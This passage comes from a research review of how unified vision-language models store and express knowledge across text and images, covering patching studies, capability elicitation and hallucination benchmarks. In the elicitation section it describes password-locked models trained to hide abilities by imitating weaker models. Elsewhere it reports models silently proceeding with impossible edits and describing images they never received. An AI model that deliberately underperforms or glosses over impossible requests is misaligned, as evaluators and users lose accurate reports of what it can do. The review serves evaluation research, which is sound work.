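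*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) had found similar timing a year earlier. The researchers replaced a picture's hidden states with those of a picture of something else. When they did this at or before the middle layer, the three models mostly gave answers about the replacement. That leaves few layers for recalling facts if a model has to finish recognizing the subject first, but the researchers note that the model might do both at once.

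Another way to test the timing is back-patching, which copies a picture's later hidden states into earlier layers so that the model can process them again. Because the extra computation might help by itself, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) also back-patched text prompts as a control. Back-patching usually helped more with pictures than with text, except on factual questions in Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, where it did little. For Gemma, this fits the probe results, since a model that recognizes the subject early has little to gain from a second pass.

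Researchers disagree about whether images and text come together late. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) argues that they can align from the first layer and criticizes earlier evidence for relying on indirect measures. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, conclude that PaliGemma-3B uses visual information late, partly because its output hardly changed when they replaced the picture's hidden states in the last layers with those from early layers. But the output would also hardly change if the necessary visual information had already passed to the text tokens, which would mean that the model used it early.

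Reasoning before answering closed much of the gap in several of Venhoff and colleagues' models, probably because a model that has written "Perito Moreno Glacier" can look up the name as it would in any text. Reasoning didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score with pictures well above its language model's score with names, so it must do more than correct late recognition. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) examined prompts that contradict what a model remembers. Back-patching narrowed the gap between text and pictures on these prompts, but reasoning did not reliably do so. The model has to set aside a remembered fact to answer them, so late retrieval may not be the main difficulty.

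### Losing a fact on the way to the image generator

Late recognition can't explain why an edited model writes that apples are blue and draws a red one, because the prompt names the apple in text. For that kind of failure, *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* measured what the image generator received. The researchers gave the same neutral prompt to each model before and after editing, in 100 cases. If C is the sequence of hidden states that the language part produces for the prompt, the relative size of the change is

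r = ‖C_edited − C_original‖ / ‖C_original‖.

They also averaged the states that reached the generator and calculated 1 minus the cosine similarity between the edited and original averages. A value of 0 means the edit did not change the average's direction.

| Model | Change in the language part's output (r) | Change in direction at the generator | The same, after reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ovis-U1 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
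| BLIP3o-4B | 0.527 | 0.031 | 0.064 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.262 | 0.018 | 0.092 |

Ovis-U1 has an extra step between its language part and its generator, a fixed projection that reduces each list of 4,096 numbers to 1,536. The researchers call this projection a bottleneck. Only about 35% of the edit's squared size lay in directions that the projection can pass on. A change in a random direction would keep 37.5% on average (1,536 / 4,096), so the projection preserved the edit no better than it would a random change.

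However, most of the weakness seems to begin in the language part of the model rather than in the projection. Ovis-U1's change was already small before the projection, at 0.078, and the relative change afterwards was 0.077. The two figures may come from different editing methods, but they suggest that the projection shrank the ordinary signal about as much as the edit. Inside the generator, the size of the change stayed almost constant from block to block.

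BLIP3o-4B's output changed the most, yet fewer than one in five of its pictures were right. These measurements show how far the hidden states moved but not whether they moved toward "blue", and some of the movement may be a side effect of other edits to the same model. The researchers didn't test whether strengthening the edit signal on its way to the generator would turn the apple blue, so the evidence for this explanation is still correlational.

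Ovis-U1 had both the largest increase in the signal after reasoning and the largest improvement in its pictures, as expected if stating the fact gives the generator a stronger signal. But the comparison is between an edited model that reasoned and an unedited model that didn't, and any added text would change the signal, even text that stated the old fact. An unedited model that also reasoned would have been a better baseline.

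*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) introduces the V-Lens, a method for seeing what a model's image generator can get from a hidden state. The V-Lens takes the hidden state of one word, rescales it, and puts it in place of "thing" in the prompt "a photo of a thing". The model's own generator then draws the result. When several unified models were asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on, the state of the word "animal" produced an image of an elephant, although neither the question nor the answer mentioned one. Across a set of such questions, the V-Lens revealed the unnamed object at least two-thirds of the time in five models. Methods that convert the same states into words rarely ranked the object among the ten most likely, so how much a hidden state seems to contain depends on how researchers read it.

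BAGEL, SenseNova-U1 and HunyuanImage-3.0 often identified what a pronoun referred to when answering in text, but the V-Lens sometimes drew the wrong object from the same pronoun. For example, in "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", the word "it" means the sandwich, but changing "ate" to "lit" makes it the candle. The drawings were right for both versions in none of 20 such pairs for BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0, and in four for SenseNova-U1. Braun and colleagues point out that a wrong drawing doesn't prove that the information was missing. The model might have stored it with another word, or in a form that the image generator can't use.

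They then trained only the text layers until the unchanged generator drew the right object from "it". On new pairs, the success rate rose from 2% to 86% in BAGEL, from 11% to 94% in SenseNova-U1 and from 6% to 86% in HunyuanImage-3.0. The generators could evidently already draw these objects but weren't getting a usable signal from the word "it".

### What predicts a disagreement and what causes one

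Most of the evidence so far links something inside a model to its mistakes without showing that one causes the other. Cho and Park tested that difference directly. They used all the questions that they had given three open models with either a picture or a recording, whether or not the two answers matched, and worked in five steps:

1. They recorded the hidden state at the point where the model was about to choose A, B, C or D.
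2. They trained a probe to predict the letter that the model would choose, right or wrong. The probe calculates a score for each letter, but only the differences between the four scores matter, so three directions are enough to describe them. Together, these directions form the Answer Subspace.
3. They removed the Answer Subspace from each hidden state. If h is the hidden state and the columns of Q are the three directions, the remainder is h − QQᵀh.
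4. They trained a second probe on the remainders for the picture and the recording, to predict whether the model would answer the two differently. They kept the two most useful directions from this probe.
5. They pushed the hidden states along each set of directions and checked whether the model's answers changed.

In the final layer, the Answer Subspace revealed the model's chosen letter at least 93% of the time. The two disagreement directions predicted whether the answers would differ with 64–72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not simply separate pictures from recordings, and removing the average difference between the two modalities hardly affected the predictions. This counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which a constant gap between modalities causes the mismatches. It is unclear what the directions represent, but they may partly reflect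 how hard or ambiguous a question is.

Cho and Park pushed the hidden states along different directions, measuring each push in standard deviations of the states' normal variation along those directions. A push of 40 standard deviations in the Answer Subspace changed 83–100% of answers, depending on the model and task. A push of 40 standard deviations along the disagreement directions changed at most 5%, about the same as pushes in random directions.

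These pushes differed in absolute size because hidden states vary much more within the Answer Subspace. For Qwen2.5-Omni's general knowledge questions, 40 standard deviations along the disagreement directions is about as far as five in the Answer Subspace (40 × 0.84 ≈ 34, and 5 × 7.24 ≈ 36). Pushes of that size changed 1.5% of answers along the disagreement directions and 9% in the Answer Subspace. The Answer Subspace still had more effect, but the gap was much smaller at matched distances. Pushes along the disagreement directions also shrank considerably in later layers, which may help explain why they had so little effect.

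Cho and Park then took questions that a model had answered the same way for the picture and the recording. When they pushed the Answer Subspace for only one of the two, the answers differed in 77–100% of cases. When they pushed it for both, only 5–25% differed. This is close to what one would expect, since the push was designed to move an answer to another letter, and moving both answers to the same letter keeps them matched. With pushes of five standard deviations or less, however, pushing both created more disagreement. The experiment shows that shifting one modality's answer representation is enough to create a mismatch, but not what causes such shifts when no one intervenes.

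Information that researchers can read from a model may have no influence on what the model does, so changing the disagreement directions may not change its behavior. The same caution applies to REST's similarity scores and to the changes measured in edited models, because neither study altered the representations to see whether the results changed.

Cho and Park compared pictures and recordings as inputs, and their models answered with a letter, so applying the results to image generation is an inference. SenseNova-U1 could draw jersey numbers that it couldn't state. If a probe found the number 10 in its hidden states while it was writing, that would not show that the model could use the number in its answer. To test that, researchers would have to replace those states with the states for a jersey with a different number and see whether the written number changed.

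In the closest test so far, Braun and colleagues trained Show-o2 so that its V-Lens pictures showed the right outcome of short stories, such as brown toast after white bread had been in a toaster. Its written answers to the training stories improved from 36% to 50% correct, but did not improve when the training pictures showed the wrong outcome. But in HunyuanImage-3.0, training with wrong pictures helped almost as much as training with right ones. On another set of 56 stories, the researchers copied the trained Show-o2's hidden states for the subject into the original model, and the original model's correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49. Those states clearly affected what the model wrote, but they contain more than the V-Lens picture shows, so something other than the pictured outcome may have caused the improvement.

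## Consequences for finding out what a model can do

A tester who asked SenseNova-U1 only written questions would have concluded that it had learned none of 50 jersey numbers, although it could draw 44 of them. A failed test can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the test was too weak to bring it out. Evaluators use capability elicitation to rule out the second explanation. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, defines capability elicitation as technical work that systematically improves a model's performance so that evaluators can measure the full range of what the model is likely to achieve.

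The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common elicitation methods, such as better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of several responses. It cites research suggesting that such methods can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computation.

Evaluators need elicitation most when they test for dangerous capabilities, because a developer who misses one may release a model without adequate safeguards. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have elicited previously unnoticed capabilities from many models, sometimes long after release. Evaluators also have no obvious stopping point. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort, but accepts that some further improvement will always be possible.

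*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that supplies the capability itself isn't reasonable, so it doesn't count as elicitation. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words can ask it to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French dictionary in the prompt.

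### When a failure is a problem of access

SenseNova-U1's failure to state the jersey numbers looks like a problem of access, which means that the model has the information in a usable form but a written question doesn't bring it out. The argument has four steps:

1. The model supplied the right answer itself. The request didn't contain the number, and luck can't explain 44 right answers out of 50.
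2. The same model failed in the other modality.
3. Both tasks depend on the same fact.
4. The model has every other skill that the failed task needs. SenseNova-U1 can write numbers, and after some practice it correctly answered most written questions about the jerseys it had practiced on.

The first two steps are harder to establish with commercial systems. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can search the web before drawing (OpenAI, 2026), so a correct picture may contain a fact that the model had to look up. If a separate image generator made the picture, a correct result is weak evidence about what the language model can do.

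The fourth step usually causes trouble when the words are right and the picture is wrong, because drawing also requires lettering and layout. If the picture is still wrong after the evaluator puts the fact in the prompt, the model probably lacks a drawing skill, and the test can't show whether it also has trouble using the fact.

Whether the missing skill matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If an evaluator is testing whether a model can produce a usable wiring diagram, layout is part of the capability and a correct written explanation isn't enough. The evaluation group METR warns that evaluators who dismiss real failures as spurious will overestimate a model. Blaming every bad picture on poor lettering would be a mistake of this kind.

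### Stating the answer before drawing it

Asking a model to write down the relevant fact before drawing made some edited facts appear in its pictures. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UReason*, tested this method on prompts that imply a picture without describing it. The model may have to work out what a short program would display, or how many objects remain after several additions and subtractions. They tested eight open models in three conditions:

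- **Direct:** the model draws from the original prompt.
- **After reasoning:** the model writes out its reasoning, ends with a refined prompt that describes the picture, and then draws with all of this text in its context.
- **Refined prompt only:** the model draws from its own refined prompt, without the original request or the rest of the reasoning.

These are the shares of correct pictures on 500 prompts, in percent:

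| Model | Direct | After reasoning | Refined prompt only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BAGEL | 6.6 | 17.8 | 62.6 |
| UniCoT-v2 | 4.2 | 23.4 | 62.0 |
| SRUM | 6.2 | 16.6 | 59.8 |
| Bagel-Zebra-CoT | 6.2 | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| ThinkMorph | 5.4 | 15.4 | 51.4 |
| UniCoT | 8.2 | 22.0 | 48.6 |
| T2I-R1 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 24.2 |
| UniMoE2 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 |

Reasoning helped every model on average, but removing most of that reasoning before the model drew helped much more. Several of the eight models are versions of BAGEL, so the results are not all independent.

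A judge model rated BAGEL's reasoning correct 93.4% of the time, but only 17.8% of its pictures were right. When BAGEL drew from its refined prompt alone, the picture score rose by 44.8 points, to 62.6%. Replacing these prompts with ones that people had checked against the right answers raised it by another 7 points, to 69.6%. The remaining 30.4% of pictures were wrong even with a full and accurate description, which suggests a lack of drawing skill. The largest loss, of 44.8 points, fits a problem of access, because BAGEL had worked out what to draw and was able to draw it.

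The length of the text explains little of that loss. When Yang and colleagues repeated the refined prompt eight times, BAGEL still scored 56.6%. They suspect that leftover details, such as intermediate totals, interfere with the drawing. BAGEL's attention to its earlier reasoning was more than half as strong as its attention to the refined prompt. That is only a correlation, but they also found that earlier reasoning lowered scores when the refined prompt stayed the same.

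Some scores also fell with reasoning. ThinkMorph's score on prompts that required it to work out a piece of text and draw it fell from 10% to 5%. T2I-R1's score fell from 6% to 4% on arithmetic and from 4% to 2% on spatial arrangements. There were only 100 prompts of each kind, so these drops could easily be due to chance. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that reasoning will help on every task.

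An evaluator could ask a model to describe the picture, then paste only that description into a new conversation. This is a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, because the model supplies the answer itself. If another model writes the description, the result shows what the two models can do together.

### Drawing the answer before stating it

Drawing a picture first helped GLM-Omni state nine of 25 jersey numbers, up from none. But on ordinary questions about images, drawing usually makes the answers worse. In November 2026, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested 13 pairs of models in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* Each pair combined a model that reads images with an image generator. The first model wrote a short request for a helpful picture, the generator made it, and the first model answered using both the original and the new picture.

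Accuracy fell in 106 of 130 comparisons, and the average loss was 3.7 percentage points. Losses were largest on VSTAR, a test about small objects in detailed images, where scores fell by 21 points on average. Gemini 3.0 Flash, generally the strongest of the models without drawing, had the largest average loss. BAGEL, which did both jobs itself, lost accuracy on eight of ten tasks.

Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 8B the same VSTAR questions and requests with and without a generated picture, to separate the effect of the picture from that of the request. The model scored 60.2% with the request alone and 49.7% with the picture added. In the main results, it scored 81.6% when it answered directly, so writing the request may also have lowered its score, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

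The generator often changed or removed the object that the question was about. On 43 questions where the model had requested a closer view, cropping the original image gave 72.1% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for a generated version. The evidence in VSTAR is already in the original image, and a new picture can only distort it. This helps explain why the results differed for the jerseys, where the model had to recall the number from memory and had been trained to do so only by drawing.

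Scores improved consistently on only one task, judging whether an object would fit in a certain place, where a picture of the object in that place could plausibly help. They rose in 12 of the 13 pairs, by as much as 23.8 points. But when Yu and colleagues kept the request the same, adding a picture from the FLUX.1 generator raised Qwen3-VL 8B's score by only 1.9 points, and the true effect could have been negative. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the extra planning.

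### Changing the input or asking for code

Changing the form of the question takes less work than either method, but its effects are hard to predict. An evaluator who asked InternVL3-8B to transcribe and solve each arithmetic problem in one response would have concluded that transcribing was useless, although it helped greatly as a separate step.

Asking a model for code that draws an image can avoid poor lettering and drawing, but the model may know the answer and still write a program that doesn't run. If other software chooses the layout, the result measures the model and the software together.

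### Training that teaches as well as reveals

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting does not. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this by hiding abilities in language models. They trained each model to do well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Recovering it on multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples.

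These models had the abilities by design, so it is fair to say that training revealed them. When an ordinary model improves after fine-tuning, it could also have learned something new. That uncertainty applies to a result in *Thinking with Generated Images*. Chern, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Anole, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to draw the objects in a prompt one at a time before combining them. Anole's score on GenEval prompts with two objects rose from 0.38 to 0.57.

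That is a large gain, but the training examples contained pictures from the FLUX.1 generators and reasoning from another model, QVQ-72B, so Anole may have learned to draw better by copying better pictures. Chern and colleagues' second experiment supports this explanation. They trained another version of Anole to draw a picture, criticize it and try again. On the two-object prompts, its first attempts scored 0.51 and its final pictures scored 0.59, so 13 of the 21 points it gained over the original model were already present in its first attempts.

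Criticism raised this version's overall GenEval score from 0.45 to 0.48, though its counting score fell from 0.24 to 0.23. On DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts, the overall score rose from 62.8 to 67.1, but two of the five categories got slightly worse. These small losses may be noise. The cleanest test of drawing in steps would be to fine-tune Anole on the same final pictures without the intermediate ones, then compare the two versions.

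For facts, evaluators can reduce the problem by training on some items and testing on others, as in the jersey experiment. The training can still improve a model's guesses. Evaluators could measure how much of the improvement came from better guessing by giving the same training to a copy of the model that never saw the original pictures.

A failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that a capability is missing. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on poor examples recovered less of the hidden ability, no matter how many examples they used. In the jersey experiment, practice questions alone failed to bring out some numbers that emerged when drawing came first.

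### The risk of picking the best result

Counting every question that a model gets right in at least one modality can overstate what it knows, because each modality gives it another chance to guess. On a question with four options, a model that guesses independently in three modalities will be wrong every time with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. It will therefore be right at least once on about 58% of questions without knowing any of the answers.

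The same problem affects models that know some of the answers. Suppose that a model can answer a certain share of the questions in every modality and guesses independently on the rest:

| Questions it can answer | Score in each modality | Right at least once in three |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 25.0% | 57.8% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 78.9% |
| 80% | 85.0% | 91.6% |

In the second row, the best-of-three score is 16 points higher than the ordinary score, although this model has no hidden ability. Real guesses may be less independent. For example, a model that always picks option A when unsure would gain nothing from the extra attempts.

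Max Modal Coverage, REST's measure of questions answered correctly in at least one form, can overstate what a model can do because it gives the model several chances at each question. Van Sprang and colleagues illustrate the measure with arithmetic problems because those have no options to guess from. Open-ended questions reduce lucky guesses, but repeated attempts can still raise the score. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in three attempts about 99% of the time, even if all three use the same form. A fair comparison would give the model three typed attempts as well as one attempt in each of three forms.

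In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the UK institute handled similar problems. It preferred open-ended questions and typically collected five answers to each, then averaged the grades. It also chose prompts and tools on one set of questions and reported the results on another. An evaluator could apply the same rule to modalities by finding the best form on the first set and using only that form on the second.

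Without a second set of questions, even choosing the single form with the highest average score inflates the result. If a model has a true accuracy of 50% in each of three forms and its results vary independently, the highest of its three scores on 100 questions will average about 54%, but the chosen form will still average 50% on new questions.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that for some risks, the best single answer may be more informative than the average. A user who can recognize a correct answer, for instance by running a program to see whether it works, can generate several answers and keep the right one. Someone who can't tell which answer is right gains much less from the extra attempts.

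They also separate wrong answers from questions the model didn't attempt. This is especially useful when comparing modalities, because a model may refuse to draw something that it would readily describe. Training a model to refuse only in text may leave the capability available in images.

### What evaluators do now

Guidance for evaluators barely covers switching modality as a way to elicit a capability. The AI Security Institute's list of elicitation methods doesn't include asking for the same answer in another form. The EU code lists the ability to process several modalities as a possible source of serious risk, and it calls for developers to match their testing to how people are expected to use a model. For an assistant that draws, that could reasonably include testing its pictures. But the elicitation methods the code lists are computation, rate limits, tools, scaffolding (software that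 guides a model through a task), fine-tuning and prompts.

Developers' reports from 2025 show the same gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies. It lists methods that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported, such as extra attempts, tools and better prompts, but repeating a test in another modality isn't among them. It found no mention of elicitation methods for models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

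Some risk tests use images. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* describes the Virology Capability Test as having 322 questions about problems in laboratory work, many with a picture. A model could get one of the picture questions wrong because it misread the picture or because it didn't know the virology. Adding a version with a written description of each picture would help distinguish these two causes.

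OpenAI came closest to testing capabilities separately for each form of answer when it made its September 2026 image models answer biology and cybersecurity questions inside pictures. The system card that reports this test also describes another, in which OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The second test measures how well the safeguards work, so a blocked picture doesn't show that the model couldn't make it.

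OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate system cards for its language models and for ChatGPT Images 2.6. This makes sense if they are separate models, but people use both through one assistant. A paired test of the whole assistant would have it answer the same open-ended questions in text and as a picture, several times each, and report how often only the picture was right.

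## Consequences for measuring hallucination

When SenseNova-U1 misstated a jersey number that it could draw correctly, a hallucination test would have counted one false answer, the same as from a model that had never seen the jersey. A hallucination rate counts false outputs, and at least three kinds of failure can produce them:

- **Missing fact:** the model never learned the fact, or learned it wrongly.
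- **Access failure:** the model has the fact but doesn't reach it in this modality.
- **Rendering failure:** the model reaches the fact but draws or writes it badly, as when Qwen-Image labelled mTORC1 as "mTJRC1".

Suppose three image generators each draw 30 of 100 facts wrongly, each because of a different one of these failures. All three have a hallucination rate of 30%, and nothing in that figure shows which is which. Two more tests on the same facts usually would:

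| Cause of the wrong picture | Written answer | Picture when the prompt supplies the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Wrong or declined | Right |
| Access failure | Right | Right |
| Rendering failure | Right | Wrong |

Wrong answers in both modalities don't prove that a fact is missing, as the table implies, because a model can have the fact and fail to reach it in either one. The distinction between a missing fact and an access failure still matters to developers, because a model that lacks a fact should look it up or decline to answer, while a model that can't access a fact it has may only need to write it down before drawing.

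### How text tests count unanswered questions

A text model can avoid a false answer by admitting that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, gives models a reason to do so. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59% in November 2026. That is a share of the questions Astra didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. Those questions were relatively few because Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test.

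An invented example shows how the hallucination rate can mislead. One model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 18 wrong, and leaves 12 unanswered, for a rate of 60% (18/30). Another gets 30 right and 28 wrong, and leaves 42 unanswered, for a rate of 40% (28/70). The second model has the lower rate but gives ten more false answers.

Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and a net score of 54, on a scale from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest.

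Rates can change quickly between models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm removed easy questions from the test in October, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% may not mean that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

### Why a picture rarely leaves a gap

A written description of a person can omit their eye color, but a color portrait from the front has to show one, whether or not the model has learned the correct color. A diffusion model has to denoise the whole image, and an autoregressive model has to choose a token for every part of it.

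Suppose a model doesn't know the eye color of 20 people. In text, it could decline all 20 questions and have a hallucination rate of zero. If it drew their portraits, choosing each eye color from four equally likely options, it would get about 15 wrong. The pictures would look far less truthful than the text, although the model lacks the same facts in both.

An image generator can avoid committing to a detail by drawing a person from behind, using black and white, or leaving a label off a diagram. But a grader can't easily tell whether such a choice reflects uncertainty or style.

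The other option is to draw nothing. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, tested whether models do this, using 1,050 pairs of image-editing requests. Each pair had one possible request and one impossible one. In one pair of mazes, for example, a single extra wall blocks the only path. None of the eight unified models refused more than 1.7% of the impossible requests. The best editor, UniREdit-BAGEL, completed 68.4% of the possible edits and refused 0.4% of the impossible ones.

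These rates are generous because Shi and colleagues gave credit for a written refusal even if a picture followed it. They did so because some of the models' interfaces always produce a picture. They also read the reasoning of five models. When a request mentioned a third pond and the image had only one, the models usually planned the edit as if all three ponds were there, or edited something else without saying so. Each of the five models went ahead without mentioning the problem in at least 96.8% of its responses to impossible requests.

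Reminding the models that they could refuse helped, but not selectively. BAGEL's refusals of impossible requests rose from zero to 55.0%, but it also refused 28.9% of the possible ones. Training worked much better. After fine-tuning on pairs of possible and impossible edits, UniREdit-BAGEL refused 93.0% of the impossible requests and only 0.8% of the possible ones, and its editing improved slightly. The models' tendency to always draw is therefore not fixed. But the training covered the same seven kinds of task as the test, and all of the refusals concerned impossible edits, so the result doesn't show whether a model could learn to decline a portrait because it doesn't know the person's eye color.

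Some commercial generators do return text instead of a picture, even for prompts that can be drawn. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* used only drawable prompts in its September 2026 test. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image returned no picture for 39 of 720 prompts in the harder set, while the GPT models always returned one. Across both sets of prompts, 14 of the 62 responses without a picture were empty, so a missing picture may be the result of a technical fault rather than the model abstaining.

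### Missing figures and blank photographs

Models can be very good at declining to answer when the prompt makes it easy. In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 376 school mathematics problems that can't be solved without their figures. Each model tried every problem three times with the figure and three times without it. Without the figure, the models declined to answer in 95.4–98.9% of attempts.

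The published counts also make it possible to calculate a rate like the one in AA-Omniscience, dividing wrong answers by wrong answers plus refusals. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Refused, no figure | Refused, with figure | Wrong / (wrong + refused), no figure | Wrong / (wrong + refused), with figure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.7 | 15.6 | 0.9 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 13.3 | 2.3 | 78.7 |
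| Grok 2 Vision | 95.4 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 89.9 |
| Grok 4 | 98.9 | 31.6 | 0.3 | 46.7 |
| o3 | 97.6 | 19.1 | 0.9 | 59.0 |
| o4-mini | 96.1 | 10.7 | 1.3 | 74.7 |

For the same models on the same problems, the rate was about 3% or less without the figure and 47–90% with it. The models could detect that a figure was missing, but they often failed to detect that they had misread one. Grok 4's refusals are weaker evidence that it detected the missing figure, because it also refused almost a third of the time when the figure was there.

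Croteau and Heffernan describe the models as appropriately calibrated, which seems too generous because their prompt told the models how to mark a problem as unsolvable and list what was missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories and added no such instructions. Leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmarks, most of them did so 90–100% of the time.

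The mathematics problems may also make missing information easier to notice, because a model can't do a calculation without the numbers. Giving the same models both sets of questions, with and without permission to refuse, would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

In June 2026, users found that assistants would "restore" photographs that didn't exist. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, tested both assistants. ChatGPT detected that nothing was attached, but it produced strange scenes when Gangwar uploaded a blank white image. Gemini returned the blank image unchanged but generated pictures when there was no attachment.

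This prompt asked for an image and forbade questions and explanatory text, so a model that followed it had no acceptable way to decline. The mathematics prompt did almost the opposite, so comparing the two doesn't show that models admit ignorance in text and invent things in pictures. A fairer test would leave out the same attachment both times, ask for a description in one case and a restored picture in the other, and allow a refusal in both.

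*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that the invented descriptions arise because ordinary training data pair each question with a matching image, so a model never learns what to do when the image is absent. It may then answer as though it had a typical image for that kind of question. Such answers are often correct. For 46.1% of the questions across the study's ten subjects, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image.

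*TRAPSBench* (2026) tested 16 models on images and videos. The models recognized nonsensical questions, such as one about the weight of a color, more readily than questions that the visual evidence couldn't answer, with a median difference of about fourfold. So even within text answers, how often a model abstains depends on whether the problem lies in the question or in the visual evidence.

### False details in image descriptions

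Early tests of image descriptions looked only for objects that weren't there. CHAIR, from 2018, compares the objects that a caption mentions with a list of those in the image. It has two versions:

- objects mentioned but not present / all objects mentioned
- captions with at least one such object / all captions

If a caption mentions a dog, a ball, a bench and a kite, and only the kite is missing from the image, its CHAIR score is 25%. A caption that mentions only the dog gets the best possible score, zero, even though it omits the ball and the bench. POPE, from 2023, avoids this problem by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a kite in the image. Half of the questions are about objects that are present and half are about objects that are absent, so a model that always says yes scores 50%. But POPE has no option to answer "I can't tell".

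Newer tests cover more kinds of error. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), which evaluates software that detects false statements in captions, sorts errors into seven types: object, attribute, number, text, relation, location and direction. Most of the models that wrote its captions produced mainly correct sentences, so collecting enough false ones required many sentences.

In all three tests, the model is given the image, so a false detail usually means that it misread the image or relied on what such images normally show. A good score is weak evidence that the model could describe a film poster from memory.

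A model can also answer correctly about an image it has invented. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. If only the final answers were scored, that model would appear to be reading X-rays it never received.

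### False details in generated images

Many image benchmarks check whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) argues for measuring hallucination separately, because a picture can satisfy the whole prompt and still show something false. For example, a prompt for a poster of the water cycle doesn't specify every arrow, so the model could draw one wrong.

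I-HallA, a 2025 benchmark, checks such facts with 1,000 sets of multiple-choice questions about generated images. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) reports that looking up relevant information before drawing improved the I-HallA scores of GPT, Gemini and Qwen image models. That suggests some of the original errors came from missing facts or access failures, since a lookup would do little to fix poor drawing.

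*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a more detailed test, which turns each prompt into several checks that a judge model can make by looking at the picture. If the prompt asks for a convex lens, one check might be whether parallel rays of light meet after passing through it. People rate image quality separately, and a factual error lowers that rating only if it also creates a visible defect.

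KnowVis also labels prompts by whether they mainly require a model to draw what the prompt states, recall knowledge or reason with it. Errors on the first kind point to rendering failures, so the labels help separate the causes. But for optional details in its open-ended prompts, a missing detail and a wrong one both score zero.

Other recent scores show why image benchmarks are hard to convert into hallucination rates. In *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 under strict marking and 40.0 under relaxed marking, while Nano Banana 2 scored 12.4 and 25.4. World knowledge is only one of the nine abilities tested, which also include counting and spatial reasoning, so Nano Banana Pro's 23.9 doesn't mean that three-quarters of its pictures contained false facts.

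*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (June 2026), a benchmark of science illustrations, separately scores three qualities from 0 to 1. GPT Image 2 led on instruction faithfulness (0.664) and reasoning enrichment (0.334), while Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro led on semantic precision (0.747) but scored only 0.234 on enrichment. Qwen's lower enrichment may partly explain its higher precision, since a picture with less added content has fewer details to get wrong.

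### When the judge is wrong

Most of these tests rely on judge models, and their mistakes affect a comparison between modalities in ways that a single accuracy figure doesn't reveal. Let r be the true share of wrong answers, and suppose a judge flips a share e of all verdicts at random. The share it reports is

r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + (1 − 2e)r.

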